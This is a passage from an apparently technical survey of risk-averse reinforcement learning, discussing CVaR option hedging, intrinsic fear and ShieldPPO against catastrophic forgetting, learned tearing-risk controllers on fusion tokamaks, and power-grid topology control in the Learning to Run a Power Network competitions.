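Zhang and Godin compared commitment with nested CVaR on their bank-share option, which was worth about 12. At the 95% level, the committed network lost an average of 4.16 in the worst 5% of one-year paths and made a mean profit of 0.22. Six versions of the nested network lost an average of 4.84 to 5.37 in their worst 5% and had a mean loss of about 1.1. When the same networks hedged options with six months to run, the nested versions lost 3.64 to 3.98 in the worst 5%, compared with 4.35 for the committed network. Nested CVaR therefore looks more useful to a seller who might have to report or close the position early, but here it reduced average profit by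 about 11% of the option's price.

Exponential utility avoids the conflict if there is no discounting. Because exp(β(x + y)) equals exp(βx) × exp(βy), money already won or lost multiplies the score of every action by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a discount factor breaks this property. Jonnagaladda and colleagues use discounting, so their algorithm applies exponential utility again at each step. They proved that this differs little from applying it once to the total when β is close to 0.

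### Is the average good enough?

Training on the average makes the most sense for someone who faces many independent losses and can survive all of them. If an owner has 1,000 plants, each with the 500 repair bill, hard running earns about 3,468 per plant each year, with a standard deviation of about 10. Even in a terrible year, the owner earns far more than the 3,285 per plant from maintenance. Training on the average also uses every simulated path, and an owner who follows the average never has a reason to abandon an earlier plan.

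A bank that sells 1,000 options on the same share doesn't get this benefit, because one jump makes it pay out on all of them at once. Training on the average loss can still produce a sensible policy if the model includes what happens after the bank runs out of money, as it did for the plant that a failure could close for good.

Another defence, suggested by Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, is to keep the average but make the reward reflect how much the owner dislikes large losses. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that this is impossible for the standard risk-averse utility functions, including exponential utility, if the reward can depend only on the current state and action. With such a reward, there is always a best policy that ignores how the agent reached its current state. But in an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a risk-averse agent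 first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a higher expected total and a less variable one, and its best choice depends on what it received first.

The proof is less damaging than it sounds, because the designer can add the running total to the state. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* describes this method for CVaR and other objectives. A bank already knows its profit so far, so the extra information costs it little. CVaR then becomes a search over averages:

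CVaR = min over q of { q + E[max(L − q, 0)]/(1 − α) }

where L is the total loss. For any fixed q, this is an ordinary average with a penalty on losses above q. At the 99.9% level, each unit of loss above q counts 1,000 times.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to express the owner's dislike of large losses in the objective or in the reward. Neither choice produces more examples of rare disasters, and a penalty of 1,000 per unit makes the estimate just as dependent on a few bad paths as averaging the worst 0.1% directly. Using CVaR makes sense for a bank whose losses arrive together and could ruin it, provided it can also estimate them credibly. For an owner of many separate plants, the extra caution would mostly just cost money.

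Some animals also seem to give up frequent gains to avoid rare disasters. In *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events* (Degoulet, Willem and colleagues, 2024), 20 rats chose repeatedly among four holes that delivered sugar pellets or time-outs. Two holes carried a less than 1% chance of a 240-second time-out. Over 41 sessions, 13 rats almost completely avoided those two, though this meant smaller everyday rewards and longer everyday time-outs. Standard Q-learning, which keeps a running value for each choice, fitted most rats' behaviour badly. For 17 of the 20, the best model gave separate, fixed weights to holes with extreme outcomes. Unlike the running estimate for the plant, a fixed weight doesn't fade during a long period without a disaster. The journal eLife judged the evidence incomplete, partly because the experiment can't easily separate a special sensitivity to rare extremes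 from a general dislike of risk.

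## Game agents and fusion plasmas: predicting danger before it arrives

An agent that learns to avoid a disaster stops collecting examples of it. If the agent learns with a neural network, further training on uneventful experience can make it forget the danger and repeat the mistake. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) names this problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push the same boulder uphill forever.

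They demonstrated it with the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm whose neural network estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state. In their simplest test, Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill moves left or right by a hundredth of the hill's width each turn, with some random slipping. Positions further to the right are higher and earn more reward, but a player who goes past the right edge falls off. The best policy is to move right up to a certain point and left beyond it. A DQN quickly learned roughly this policy, but with more training it alternated between this and always moving right. The rate of falls settled at a constant level and never declined.

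An agent that keeps its estimates in a table doesn't have this problem. When the owner stopped running the plant hard after a failure, the estimate of −40 didn't change. In a neural network, all the estimates depend on the same parameters, so training on safe states also shifts the estimates for dangerous ones.

A larger penalty for falling doesn't help for long. A DQN learns from a store of past experience, and once newer experience has replaced the falls, their penalty no longer affects training. Storing all past experience only slows this loss, because falls still become a smaller share of the data. If an agent falls 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and then takes another ten million safe steps, falls drop from 1% of its data to 0.001%.

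### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second neural network called the fear model. It estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow state s within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states within that radius into a permanent danger buffer and the earlier states from the same episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from each buffer, so dangerous states make up half of its examples however rare catastrophes become.

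Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from the usual Q-learning target, so the DQN adjusts Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − λF(s′)

where the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent therefore loses reward for entering states that used to lead to disaster, and doesn't need to suffer the disaster again to be reminded.

Like the simulator in the telecommunications network, where half of the steps could be failures, the equal split makes danger more common in training than in the record, but here no weights correct for the difference. If one recorded state in 1,000 precedes a catastrophe, a state with that average risk gets a score of about 0.5. Intrinsic fear assumes that the best policy would rarely or never go near a disaster, and it doesn't weigh a disaster against the gains from risking it.

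In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary DQN typically dropped the pole or ran off the track 4,000 to 5,000 times. With a short fear radius, some agents with intrinsic fear failed only a few hundred times in millions of steps, but others did badly. In the bad runs, the fear model gave high scores only to the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to recover. In the good runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, so it also identified mildly dangerous states. The researchers then set the radius to 20.

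Replaying failures more often, without a fear model, did no better than the ordinary DQN. The agent apparently needed a penalty on the states that led up to the disaster, as well as extra examples of the disaster itself.

Intrinsic fear raised the score in three Atari games, but its effect on safety was mixed. Each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not hit them, agents with intrinsic fear lost fewer lives. In the underwater game Seaquest, they lost fewer lives early on but later adopted a style of play that scored more points and lost more lives. A fear factor of 0.5 was evidently too small to prevent that shift.

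In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, a later and expanded version of the 2016 paper, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward an agent loses by being too cautious. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time. Training with fear then lowers the average reward per step by at most λε, where λ is the fear factor. With ε at 1% and the Atari fear factor of 0.5, the loss is at most 0.005. With the factor of 40 from Adventure Seeker, the limit is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee because the average reward per step cannot exceed 1.

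Intrinsic fear would not help the plant's owner, because the failures come without warning. Every morning looks the same, so the fear model would give every morning the same score and penalize both actions equally, which wouldn't change which action is better. If the machines vibrated for a week before they broke, the model could learn to predict failures from the vibration. Lipton and colleagues warn that the method might fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state.

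### A list of known mistakes

A simpler defence against forgetting is to record the mistakes. Shperberg, Liu and Stone did this in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) with ShieldPPO, which adds a list of catastrophic actions to a standard learning algorithm called PPO. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, the algorithm stores the state and the action, and the agent can never choose that action in that state again. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the list blocks the first, the others rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

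The researchers tested ShieldPPO on a grid where the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes have no lava, but the lava can be arranged in about 2 × 10²⁵ ways. The agent can't see the lava and receives only a code for the current arrangement, so what it learns about one arrangement doesn't help it with another.

Over five runs, ShieldPPO was the only method that reliably learned the best policy. Ordinary PPO and a method based on CVaR mostly learned not to move, which is why the CVaR method had the lowest rate of mistakes. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that PPO stopped moving because it was penalized repeatedly for the same mistakes, whereas ShieldPPO was penalized only once for each. Ten agents sharing a list reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate lists.

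These results depend on three strong assumptions: the states are discrete, the common mistakes fit in memory, and the agent learns immediately which action was the mistake. The last is often the hardest to satisfy. If a car loses its grip on ice, the fatal mistake may have been driving too fast ten seconds earlier, in which case blocking the final turn of the wheel would not prevent the crash. Cart-Pole agents with too short a fear radius had a similar problem.

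A list is therefore enough when the same situations recur exactly, a few of them cause most of the harm, someone can trace each accident to its cause, and it is acceptable for each mistake to happen once. Continuous sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so the list would almost never apply. KataGo's developers had a similar problem even on a discrete board, because each patch covered the attacks they had seen but missed close variants.

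Chance is a problem for lists too. After the plant's first failure, a list would permanently ban running it hard, even if failures were rare enough that running it hard was the better policy.

### Pressure and tearing in a tokamak

Fusion researchers have used a learned danger score on real hardware, where states are continuous and a list of them would be useless. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines a very hot plasma with magnetic fields. Raising the pressure produces more fusion in the moment, but it can also trigger a tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect. The plasma then loses energy it can't regain, and operators often lose control of it completely, which is called a disruption. Even a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France.

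In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The controller sets the power of the beams that heat the plasma and adjusts the shape of its cross-section. In some conditions lower pressure also causes tearing, so keeping the pressure low would not always be safe.

Seo and colleagues first trained a neural network on data from past DIII-D experiments, which they labelled as stable or tearing using signals from magnetic sensors. The network takes measurements from across the plasma, together with the planned beam power and plasma shape, and predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds later. It also predicts the likelihood of tearing at that time as a score T between 0 and 1, which they call "tearability".

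This predictor then served as the simulator for reinforcement learning. The reward is

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is a standard measure of plasma pressure and k is a risk threshold that the researchers choose. Suppose β is 2 and k is 0.5. At a score of 0.49 the reward is 2, at 0.51 it is −0.01, and at 0.9 it is −0.4. Nearly all of the penalty comes from losing the reward for pressure at the threshold. Below it, extra risk costs nothing, so a score of 0.49 is as good as 0.01. The cost of a disruption appears nowhere in the formula, and the choice of k has to stand in for it.

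The training also has a shorter horizon than the term "reinforcement learning" suggests. Each iteration draws a plasma state at random from past experiments, lets the controller choose an action, and scores the outcome predicted for 25 milliseconds later. This is close to optimising each step separately, with a reward that counts predicted danger against the action that caused it, so most of the foresight comes from the predictor.

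### Three thresholds on DIII-D

Seo and colleagues tested controllers with three thresholds, one experiment each, and compared them with conventional control.

| Controller | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Conventional, target pressure 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 |
| Conventional, target pressure 1.7 | Stable |
| Learned, threshold 0.2 | Score below 0.2 until 5 seconds, then a large instability at 5.5 |
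| Learned, threshold 0.5 | Stable until the planned end |
| Learned, threshold 0.7 | Lasted until the planned end, but the score stayed near 0.7 after 3.5 seconds |

The controller with the middle threshold achieved more pressure over time than the stable conventional run. The most cautious controller failed because it could not cut the beam power enough, not because of the predictor. In a later analysis, the predictor's score rose 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to cut the power. But the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-performance state, and the training had not included this minimum. The controller had so often reduced the power earlier that it had little left to cut.

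Adding the minimum to the simulator might not have been enough, because a reward that covers only the next 25 milliseconds gives no credit for keeping some power in reserve. A value function trained over the whole experiment could give that credit.

Each threshold was tested in only one run, so these outcomes can't show that 0.5 is the best setting. Across the whole session, every experiment but one disrupted before the learned controller took over, and only two did afterwards. This comparison overstates the controller's benefit because the "before" group includes runs in which tearing began before the controller had started. One of the two later disruptions followed an unrelated loss of plasma current.

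The score is also not a probability. With the threshold set at 0.5, the score stayed just below it until the end, and no tearing occurred. If a score of 0.4 meant a 40% chance of tearing every 25 milliseconds, a plasma held there for one second would avoid tearing about once in 750 million attempts. The score can still rank states by danger, but multiplying it by the damage from a disruption would not show whether a risk is worth taking.

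The same group later used a predicted tearing risk without reinforcement learning. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* (Rothstein, Seo and colleagues) describes a simple rule that divides several microwave sources between suppressing tearing and driving electric current away from the centre of the plasma, which helps to sustain a high-performance mode of operation. In an example from *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025), the first source switches to suppression when the predicted risk passes 10%, the second at 20%, and so on, so the response grows with the risk. If an essential measurement fails, the controller sends no command, although according to the paper, inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action.

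### When staying put is rewarded

Too much caution can also stop a controller from learning its task. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a controller in simulation to start up the plasma in EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The plasma starts small and touching the inner wall. The controller has to increase the current and then detach the plasma from the wall into a "diverted" shape. Detaching it is risky because a failed attempt ends the episode. A controller that never tries still earns a fairly high reward for keeping the plasma stable against the wall, much like the agents that avoided crossing the lava grid.

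The researchers added a bonus of 1 for each millisecond the plasma is diverted, on top of an ordinary reward between 0 and 1. If the ordinary reward would be close to 1 with or without diversion, a successful attempt to divert the plasma roughly doubles the controller's future reward, and a failed one reduces it to zero. An attempt is then worthwhile if it succeeds more than half the time. Without the bonus, even a small risk of failure would be a reason not to try.

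The discount factor of 0.99 per millisecond also limits the controller to an effective horizon of about 100 milliseconds. The plasma's density can take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to a change in fuelling, so some consequences of a decision receive very little weight.

The controller formed the diverted shape in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios and held it to the end in 58%. For the highest third of target currents, the figures were 59% and 28%. Adishchev and colleagues believe many of the high-current targets were not achievable without extra heating, so the controller did not cause all of those failures. They intend the controller for designing experiments and say it is not yet precise enough to control a real machine.

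### Relying on the danger score

A learned danger score can be right on average and still lead a policy into dangerous states. Suppose ten beam settings all have a true risk of 0.6, and the predictor scores five of them at 0.45 and five at 0.75. A controller with a threshold of 0.5 rejects the five with high scores and chooses among the rest. The errors cancel out on average, but every setting the controller accepts has a true risk above the threshold. The more strongly a policy optimizes for reward near the threshold, the more it selects for states whose danger the predictor underestimates.

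For this reason, a controller can't be judged using the same predictor it was trained on. Seo and colleagues tested their controller on 1,000 plasma states from past experiments. It lowered the predicted tearability in 98.6% of the unstable cases and raised the pressure in 90.7% of the stable ones. This confirms that the controller learned what it was rewarded for, but a controller trained on a bad predictor could score just as well. The DIII-D experiments are better evidence because they used real plasma, which could reveal errors in the predictor. But there were few experiments, and their measurements stayed within the range of the training data.

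Lipton and colleagues tried to limit this risk by proving that an imperfect fear model does less harm as it gets more training examples. The proof uses a standard bound on classification errors, which assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. But a policy that avoids the states marked as dangerous visits other states, on which the fear model may have had little training.

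A successful controller also makes the predictor harder to improve. When the controller cuts the power after a high score and no tearing follows, the record doesn't show whether it prevented a disaster or reacted to a false alarm. As the controller gets better at avoiding tearing, new experiments also produce fewer examples of it. If the predictor trained only on recent data, it could forget the danger, just as the DQN forgot the edge of the hill. Permanently storing examples of old disasters prevents that, but those examples describe the machine as it was at the time.

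Even a good predictor depends on its sensors. In Seo and colleagues' analysis, changing the measured electron density by 10% changed the tearability by about 20% on average. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) tested the effect of a false reading in a simulation of a tokamak the size of ITER. The policy had to hold the plasma's energy at 270 megajoules. When the sensor read 50 megajoules too low, the policy raised the true energy to about 318 megajoules, 18% above the target, which brought the reading back near 270. Choi and colleagues count this as a success because it shows that the policy responds to measurements and hasn't memorised settings. In a plasma close to its stability limit, the same response could cause the instability.

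The policy coped better with changed physics. Without retraining, it controlled two simulated plasmas whose heat flow, density and heating differed from those in training. Its typical error was 4–5%, compared with about 3% in the original simulation. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on the real DIII-D. One of their plasma-shape controllers, trained with only short bursts of heating, still worked under strong continuous heating, though with larger errors until the heating stopped. These tests measured how closely a policy kept to its targets, not whether a danger predictor still works when the physics changes, which is harder to test because each wrong answer could mean a disruption.

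More warning would make some errors less harmful. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) describes a method that picks out faint patterns in sensor signals. In one DIII-D experiment, it flagged activity in the plasma's core 0.7 seconds before tearing began, more than twice the warning that the cautious controller had. A single case does not show how often the method would raise false alarms.

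### Shutting down safely

A controller that predicts danger can also shut the plasma down, but the shutdown is itself dangerous because the plasma can disrupt while its current is still high. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to shut down the plasma in SPARC, a tokamak that was still under construction. The policy has to reduce the current from 8.7 million amperes to below 2 million, a level at which existing machines have operated safely.

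This policy's reward penalises it for crossing limits on eight measurable quantities that tend to be linked with disruptions, such as how fast the plasma loses energy, so it does not need a predictor trained on past disruptions. The simulator combines known physics with a neural network, and the researchers fitted it to only 336 simulated shutdowns. Models trained on data from real tokamaks have often used more than 10,000 experiments, which a new machine can't supply. To allow for errors in the simulator, the researchers varied its physical parameters at random during training.

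Nobody knows exactly where the eight limits should be, so the policy takes them as inputs. Operators can tighten one after a surprise and get a new plan within seconds, without retraining. In a more detailed simulator, the policy reduced the current while staying within the researchers' limits. When they made the limits stricter, it slightly exceeded one near the end of the shutdown and had trouble staying within the limit on energy loss, even when they raised the penalty. The researchers suspect that in some cases no policy could meet that limit.

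Wang and colleagues propose using the policy to generate a library of shutdown plans for different conditions, rather than letting it run a new reactor directly. They would check each plan in better simulators and load only the approved ones into the machine. Engineers can inspect a fixed plan far more easily than a neural network. But a fixed plan can't react to events, so the library protects the machine only in conditions close to those its designers thought to simulate.

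## Electricity grids: relieving an overload now or preventing a blackout later

Unlike tokamak operators, who can end an experiment when the danger rises, grid operators have to keep supplying power while they deal with the danger. An action that relieves an overload now can also leave the grid less able to survive the next failure.

### How one line can cause a blackout

A transmission line overheats if it carries too much power. The heat makes the line sag towards the ground and can damage equipment, so automatic protection disconnects, or "trips", a line that stays overloaded. Its power then shifts to the remaining lines, along routes determined by physics rather than by operators. If this overloads other lines, they trip too, and the failure can spread until a whole region loses power.

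Suppose three identical lines supply a city, each with a limit of 100 megawatts. When the city needs 180, each line carries 60, and losing one leaves the other two at 90. When it needs 240, each line carries 80, and losing one leaves the other two at 120. When one of those trips, the last line has to carry all 240. No line is overloaded at the start in either case, but in the second a single failure is enough to cause a blackout.

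Operators usually follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after losing any single component. They can pay power stations to change their output or change the layout of the grid, which costs very little. In a typical substation, each line, generator or group of customers connects to one of two metal bars, called busbars. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the routes power can take and can reduce the load on a heavily loaded line.

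Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*, point out that changing the grid's layout affects both its current state and which actions will be available later. The best layout for the next five minutes may therefore be a bad one when a line fails.

### The power network competitions

In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which programs operate a simulated grid. The smallest grid has 14 substations and 20 lines, and later competitions used grids with 36 and 118 substations. Each step represents five minutes, and a full run on the smallest grid covers 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

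In the version that Manczak and colleagues describe, a line trips immediately if it carries more than 150% of its limit. The program has 10 minutes to fix a smaller overload. It can rearrange only one substation per step and must then wait 15 minutes before changing the same one again. The run ends if any customer or generator loses its connection, or if the program's changes split the grid.

Most programs do nothing until the load on the busiest line passes a threshold, often 95% of its limit. A greedy agent then simulates every permitted action one step ahead and takes the one that results in the lowest load on the busiest line. This is per-step optimisation. Unlike the plant's owner, though, the agent doesn't have to learn what its actions do, because it can try them in the simulator first.

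Simple rules of this kind have done well in the competitions. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), reports that a team using the greedy rule with 208 possible actions came second in 2021. In 2022 the second-placed team used a brute-force search, having also tried reinforcement learning without getting better results. The third-placed team used no learning either.

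Every winning entry included a learned component, but almost all combined it with simulation and hand-written rules, such as reconnecting a tripped line as soon as possible. The survey describes only one winner, from 2019, as purely learned.

### Greedy agents against learned agents

Van der Sar and colleagues also ran their own comparison on the 14-substation grid. The greedy agent chose from 133 actions. The learned agents used PPO, the standard algorithm on which ShieldPPO is based, with a discount factor of 0.99. In half of the tests, an opponent attacked the grid, using settings from Manczak and colleagues, whose opponent disconnects a randomly chosen line twice a day for four hours each time.

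| Agent | Steps survived without attacks | Steps survived with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 9.0% |
| PPO, trained without attacks | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| PPO, trained with attacks | 57.9% | 5.7% |

With attacks, no agent completed a run, and the greedy agent lasted about two and a half days out of 28. Short-sightedness does not seem to explain these failures, because the PPO agents had a long-run objective and did worse than the greedy agent in both conditions.

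Training with attacks made PPO slightly better at surviving them but much worse when there were none. Its performance stopped improving early in training, and van der Sar and colleagues suggest that it did not learn effectively, so this result is weak evidence of what a well-trained agent could do.

The attacks may also have been too severe for any agent to survive for long. Another team, cited in the survey, found that disabling certain lines leaves the grid almost impossible to operate. If no action after an attack can prevent a blackout, foresight helps only if the agent prepares beforehand, and perhaps not even then. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest repeating the tests with a more balanced opponent.

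Better settings helped the learned agents but didn't put them ahead. With the best options combined, PPO survived 96.9% of steps without attacks. With attacks, it was limited to nine actions that experts had chosen for their robustness, and it survived 8.6% of steps, compared with 9.9% for a greedy agent using the same nine actions.

In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026) reached 99.3% on the same grid without attacks, using a neural network that takes a compact map of the grid as its input. Learned agents therefore almost match the greedy agent when there are no attacks, but they can't beat it because it already survives every step.

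Acting earlier did not help either. On the quiet grid, PPO agents trained and tested to step in at 80% of a line's limit survived only 45% of steps, compared with 97% for agents that waited until 99%. With attacks in both training and testing, the figures were 1.7% and 7.0%. The early agents made more changes that achieved nothing, and any unnecessary change can make the layout worse. An agent needs to know which changes will matter later, and lowering the threshold doesn't provide that information.

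### The opposite result

Manczak and colleagues found that when lines failed at random, learned agents lasted 2.6 to 5.6 times as long as a greedy agent. The best learned agent, which used one network to choose a substation and another to choose its layout, survived for about 18 of the 28 days. The greedy agent lasted about three days and never completed a run. They concluded that handling line failures requires looking several steps ahead, which a greedy agent does not do.

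The greedy agents did about equally badly in both studies, so the disagreement is about the learned agents. Van der Sar and colleagues copied the opponent from Manczak and colleagues but used a newer version of the 14-substation grid, and Manczak and colleagues had adjusted the line limits on theirs. A good policy may simply be easier to learn on one grid than on the other.

The studies also reported their results differently. Manczak and colleagues tested the best training run of each type of agent, whereas van der Sar and colleagues averaged five runs. This choice could affect the results, because the 12 training runs of Manczak and colleagues' best agent split into a good group and a bad one. But it can't explain the whole difference between the studies, since Manczak and colleagues saw a similar ranking when they averaged over runs. So long-run learning can beat a greedy rule on a grid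 with failures, but neither study isolated the details that the advantage depends on.

### Checking the next failure before acting

A greedy agent can also take future failures into account without learning a value function. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, built the N-1 rule into one. For each action a, their agent simulates the loss of each line l in a chosen set and records the load on the busiest remaining line, ρ(a, l). It then chooses

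a* = argminₐ maxₗ ρ(a, l)

which is the action with the lowest load in its worst case. Suppose one action brings the busiest line down to 80% of its limit, but a further failure would push a line to 130%. Another brings it down only to 90%, but no single failure would push any line above 98%. An ordinary greedy agent takes the first action and the N-1 agent takes the second.

Lehna and colleagues tested this on the 36-substation grid with attacks. On the competition's scale, doing nothing scores 0 and completing every run scores 80. The original greedy agent scored 38.4, and adding the N-1 check raised this to 41.9. Also returning the grid to its original layout in quiet periods raised the score to 48.9, a gain about twice as large as that from the N-1 check.

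A learned agent with the same two improvements scored 49.1, which was not a significant difference, and its main advantage was speed. It had started by imitating the rule-based agent, and it used the simulator to check its own suggestions.

The N-1 check penalizes an action today for harm that could follow later, and somebody has to choose which harm to include. The check also doesn't account for probability, so a line that fails once a century counts as much as one that fails every month. Two lines failing together don't count at all.

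### What learning adds on larger grids

*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) uses greedy search as the near-ideal reference, or "oracle", on the smaller grids. On the 14-substation grid without attacks, greedy search and the paper's own learned agent both survived all 2,017 steps of each one-week test, while ordinary PPO averaged 1,679 steps.

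On the 36-substation grid, their agent earned about 95% of the greedy agent's reward and was roughly 200 times faster. The speed comes from a neural network that predicts how heavily loaded the busiest line will be one step after each action. The agent uses these predictions to narrow its options, so much of its skill comes from quickly approximating the greedy rule, although its policy is trained on long-run reward.

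Speed isn't yet a strong reason to replace the greedy agent. On the 36-substation grid, it needed an average of 0.18 seconds per step, and each step lasts five minutes. Looking further ahead takes far more computation. That grid has about 67,000 possible actions and 59 lines, so a full N-1 check of every action takes about four million simulations. Trying every sequence of two actions takes about 4.5 billion. A learned policy that picks out a few promising actions makes this kind of planning more practical.

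The 118-substation test was much harder, with an opponent that could disconnect up to three lines at once. On average, ordinary PPO survived 113 steps, Dogoulis and Cordy's agent survived 435, and a specialised agent adapted from the winner of the 2023 competition survived 718. Even the best agent therefore lasted only about two and a half days on average, so success on the small grid doesn't automatically carry over. These averages are rough because each grid had only five test weeks.

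### A reward for survival alone

A learned agent also needs a reward. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) found in *Learning to Run Power Networks* that the obvious choice for a grid, rewarding everything operators want, can work badly. They compared several rewards by training agents on the 14-substation grid with a tree search like AlphaZero's.

The survival reward was 1 for each step that the grid kept running and 0 if it failed or the agent tried an illegal action. The composite reward was

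R = 30 R₁ + 200 R₂ + 20 R₃ + 3 R₄

where R₁ depends on the cost of redispatch and lost power, R₂ is higher when overloads are smaller, R₃ is higher when the layout is closer to the original one, and R₄ rewards spare capacity.

With the survival reward, agents at their peak kept the grid running for an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps, or more than 27 days. With the composite reward, they averaged 4,484 steps, or fewer than 16 days. They averaged 7,485 steps with a reward that penalised heavily loaded and disconnected lines, and 6,705 with one for reducing transmission losses. Zetto and colleagues describe no line attacks in these tests, so the results belong with the quiet-grid figures above.

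Each goal in the composite reward is sensible, and a grid that meets all of them will usually be safe. But the reward becomes a problem when an agent can score more by accepting an earlier blackout. Suppose the original layout scores 10 points per step but leads to a blackout after 100 steps, while an unusual layout scores 8 points per step and keeps the grid running. A search that looks 110 steps ahead chooses the original layout, which totals 1,000 points against 880, even though the blackout falls within those 110 steps. The unusual layout takes the lead only after step 125. With a discount factor of 0.98, it never does, because the original layout's total reaches about 434 points and the unusual layout's never exceeds 400.

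With a reward of 1 per step, the scores after 110 steps are 100 and 110. When outcomes are certain, surviving longer always gives a higher total with this reward, for any discount factor above 0.

Zetto and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Their search ends by choosing the action whose branch survives longest, so a survival reward guides the search by the same criterion as the final choice. A reward that penalises small changes in line loads can steer the search away from a branch that looks worse for a while but contains the action that keeps the grid running.

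Zetto and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately, and the size of the rewards may also have mattered. The search gives a bonus to rarely tried actions, as AlphaZero does in chess, but this bonus doesn't grow with the reward. They don't mention rescaling the rewards, so a composite reward with weights as high as 200 may have outweighed the bonus, causing the search to explore too little.

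Other evidence on rewards is mixed. Manczak and colleagues found that agents with very different survival times earned similar average rewards for keeping line loads low and even, which suggests that this reward was a poor guide to survival. But when van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO with six different rewards on the quiet grid, every agent survived between 84% and 89% of steps. The agent trained with a constant reward for survival came second, with 88%. They didn't test Zetto and colleagues' composite reward, so their results don't directly contradict that study. The choice of reward may matter more for a tree search than for PPO.

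The test was also unusually favourable to the survival reward. Without intervention, this grid fails after about three days, so the agent encounters many blackouts in training. On a grid that almost never fails, nearly every policy would receive the same reward, so the agent would have little information about which policies are better. Intermediate rewards are meant to provide that information, because line loads change at every step even when blackouts are rare.

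A survival reward also leaves out cost. This did little harm here because the agents could only change the grid's layout, which is almost free. An agent that could also pay power stations to change their output would not be rewarded for spending less. Zetto and colleagues suggest trying layout changes first and turning to power stations only when those run out, which keeps costs down without adding them to the reward.

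### Looking ahead without learning

The best agent in Zetto and colleagues' study looked ahead, but it is less clear how much learning helped it. In a separate comparison, search without guidance from a neural network reached 7,220 steps, and search guided by learned action probabilities reached 7,250. The unguided version also needed fewer training steps. A third version, closer to AlphaZero, used a network to estimate the value of each action, but Zetto and colleagues considered it unattractive because it was so slow.

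All of their tree-search agents also followed hand-written rules. They left the grid alone while every line was below 98% of its limit, reconnected tripped lines, and returned to the original layout in quiet periods. Zetto and colleagues conclude that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient" and suggest that the agents' skill may come more from the search and the rules than from the learned policy. Research on search continues, for instance in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026).

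This weakens the case for learning more than it weakens the case for long-run optimisation. A search that follows each action for many steps can reveal that an action that looks good at first leads to a blackout, with or without a neural network to guide it. The 14-substation grid has only about 200 distinct actions and a reliable simulator, so learned guidance is much less necessary than in chess. It should help more on a large grid, but Zetto and colleagues tested only the small one.

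### From the simulator to a national grid

A national transmission grid can have thousands of nodes, while the largest competition grid has 118 substations. The number of possible layouts also grows much faster than the grid. Lehna and colleagues note that a single well-connected substation accounts for about 98% of the possible layout changes on the 36-substation grid.

The simulations leave out other parts of an operator's job. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that the software handles voltage and the balance between supply and demand. The basic rules also don't require the grid to be ready for the loss of a line, though real operators plan for it all the time.

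The simulated failures are far too frequent as well. Manczak and colleagues' tests have two outages a day across five lines, so each line fails every two and a half days on average. If a real line failed once a year, an agent would see about 146 times too many outages in training. Unlike the telecommunications simulator, these grid experiments don't reweight the results to correct for this. An agent trained this way would spend too much on protection if protection cost money, but the experiments don't show this because layout changes are free.

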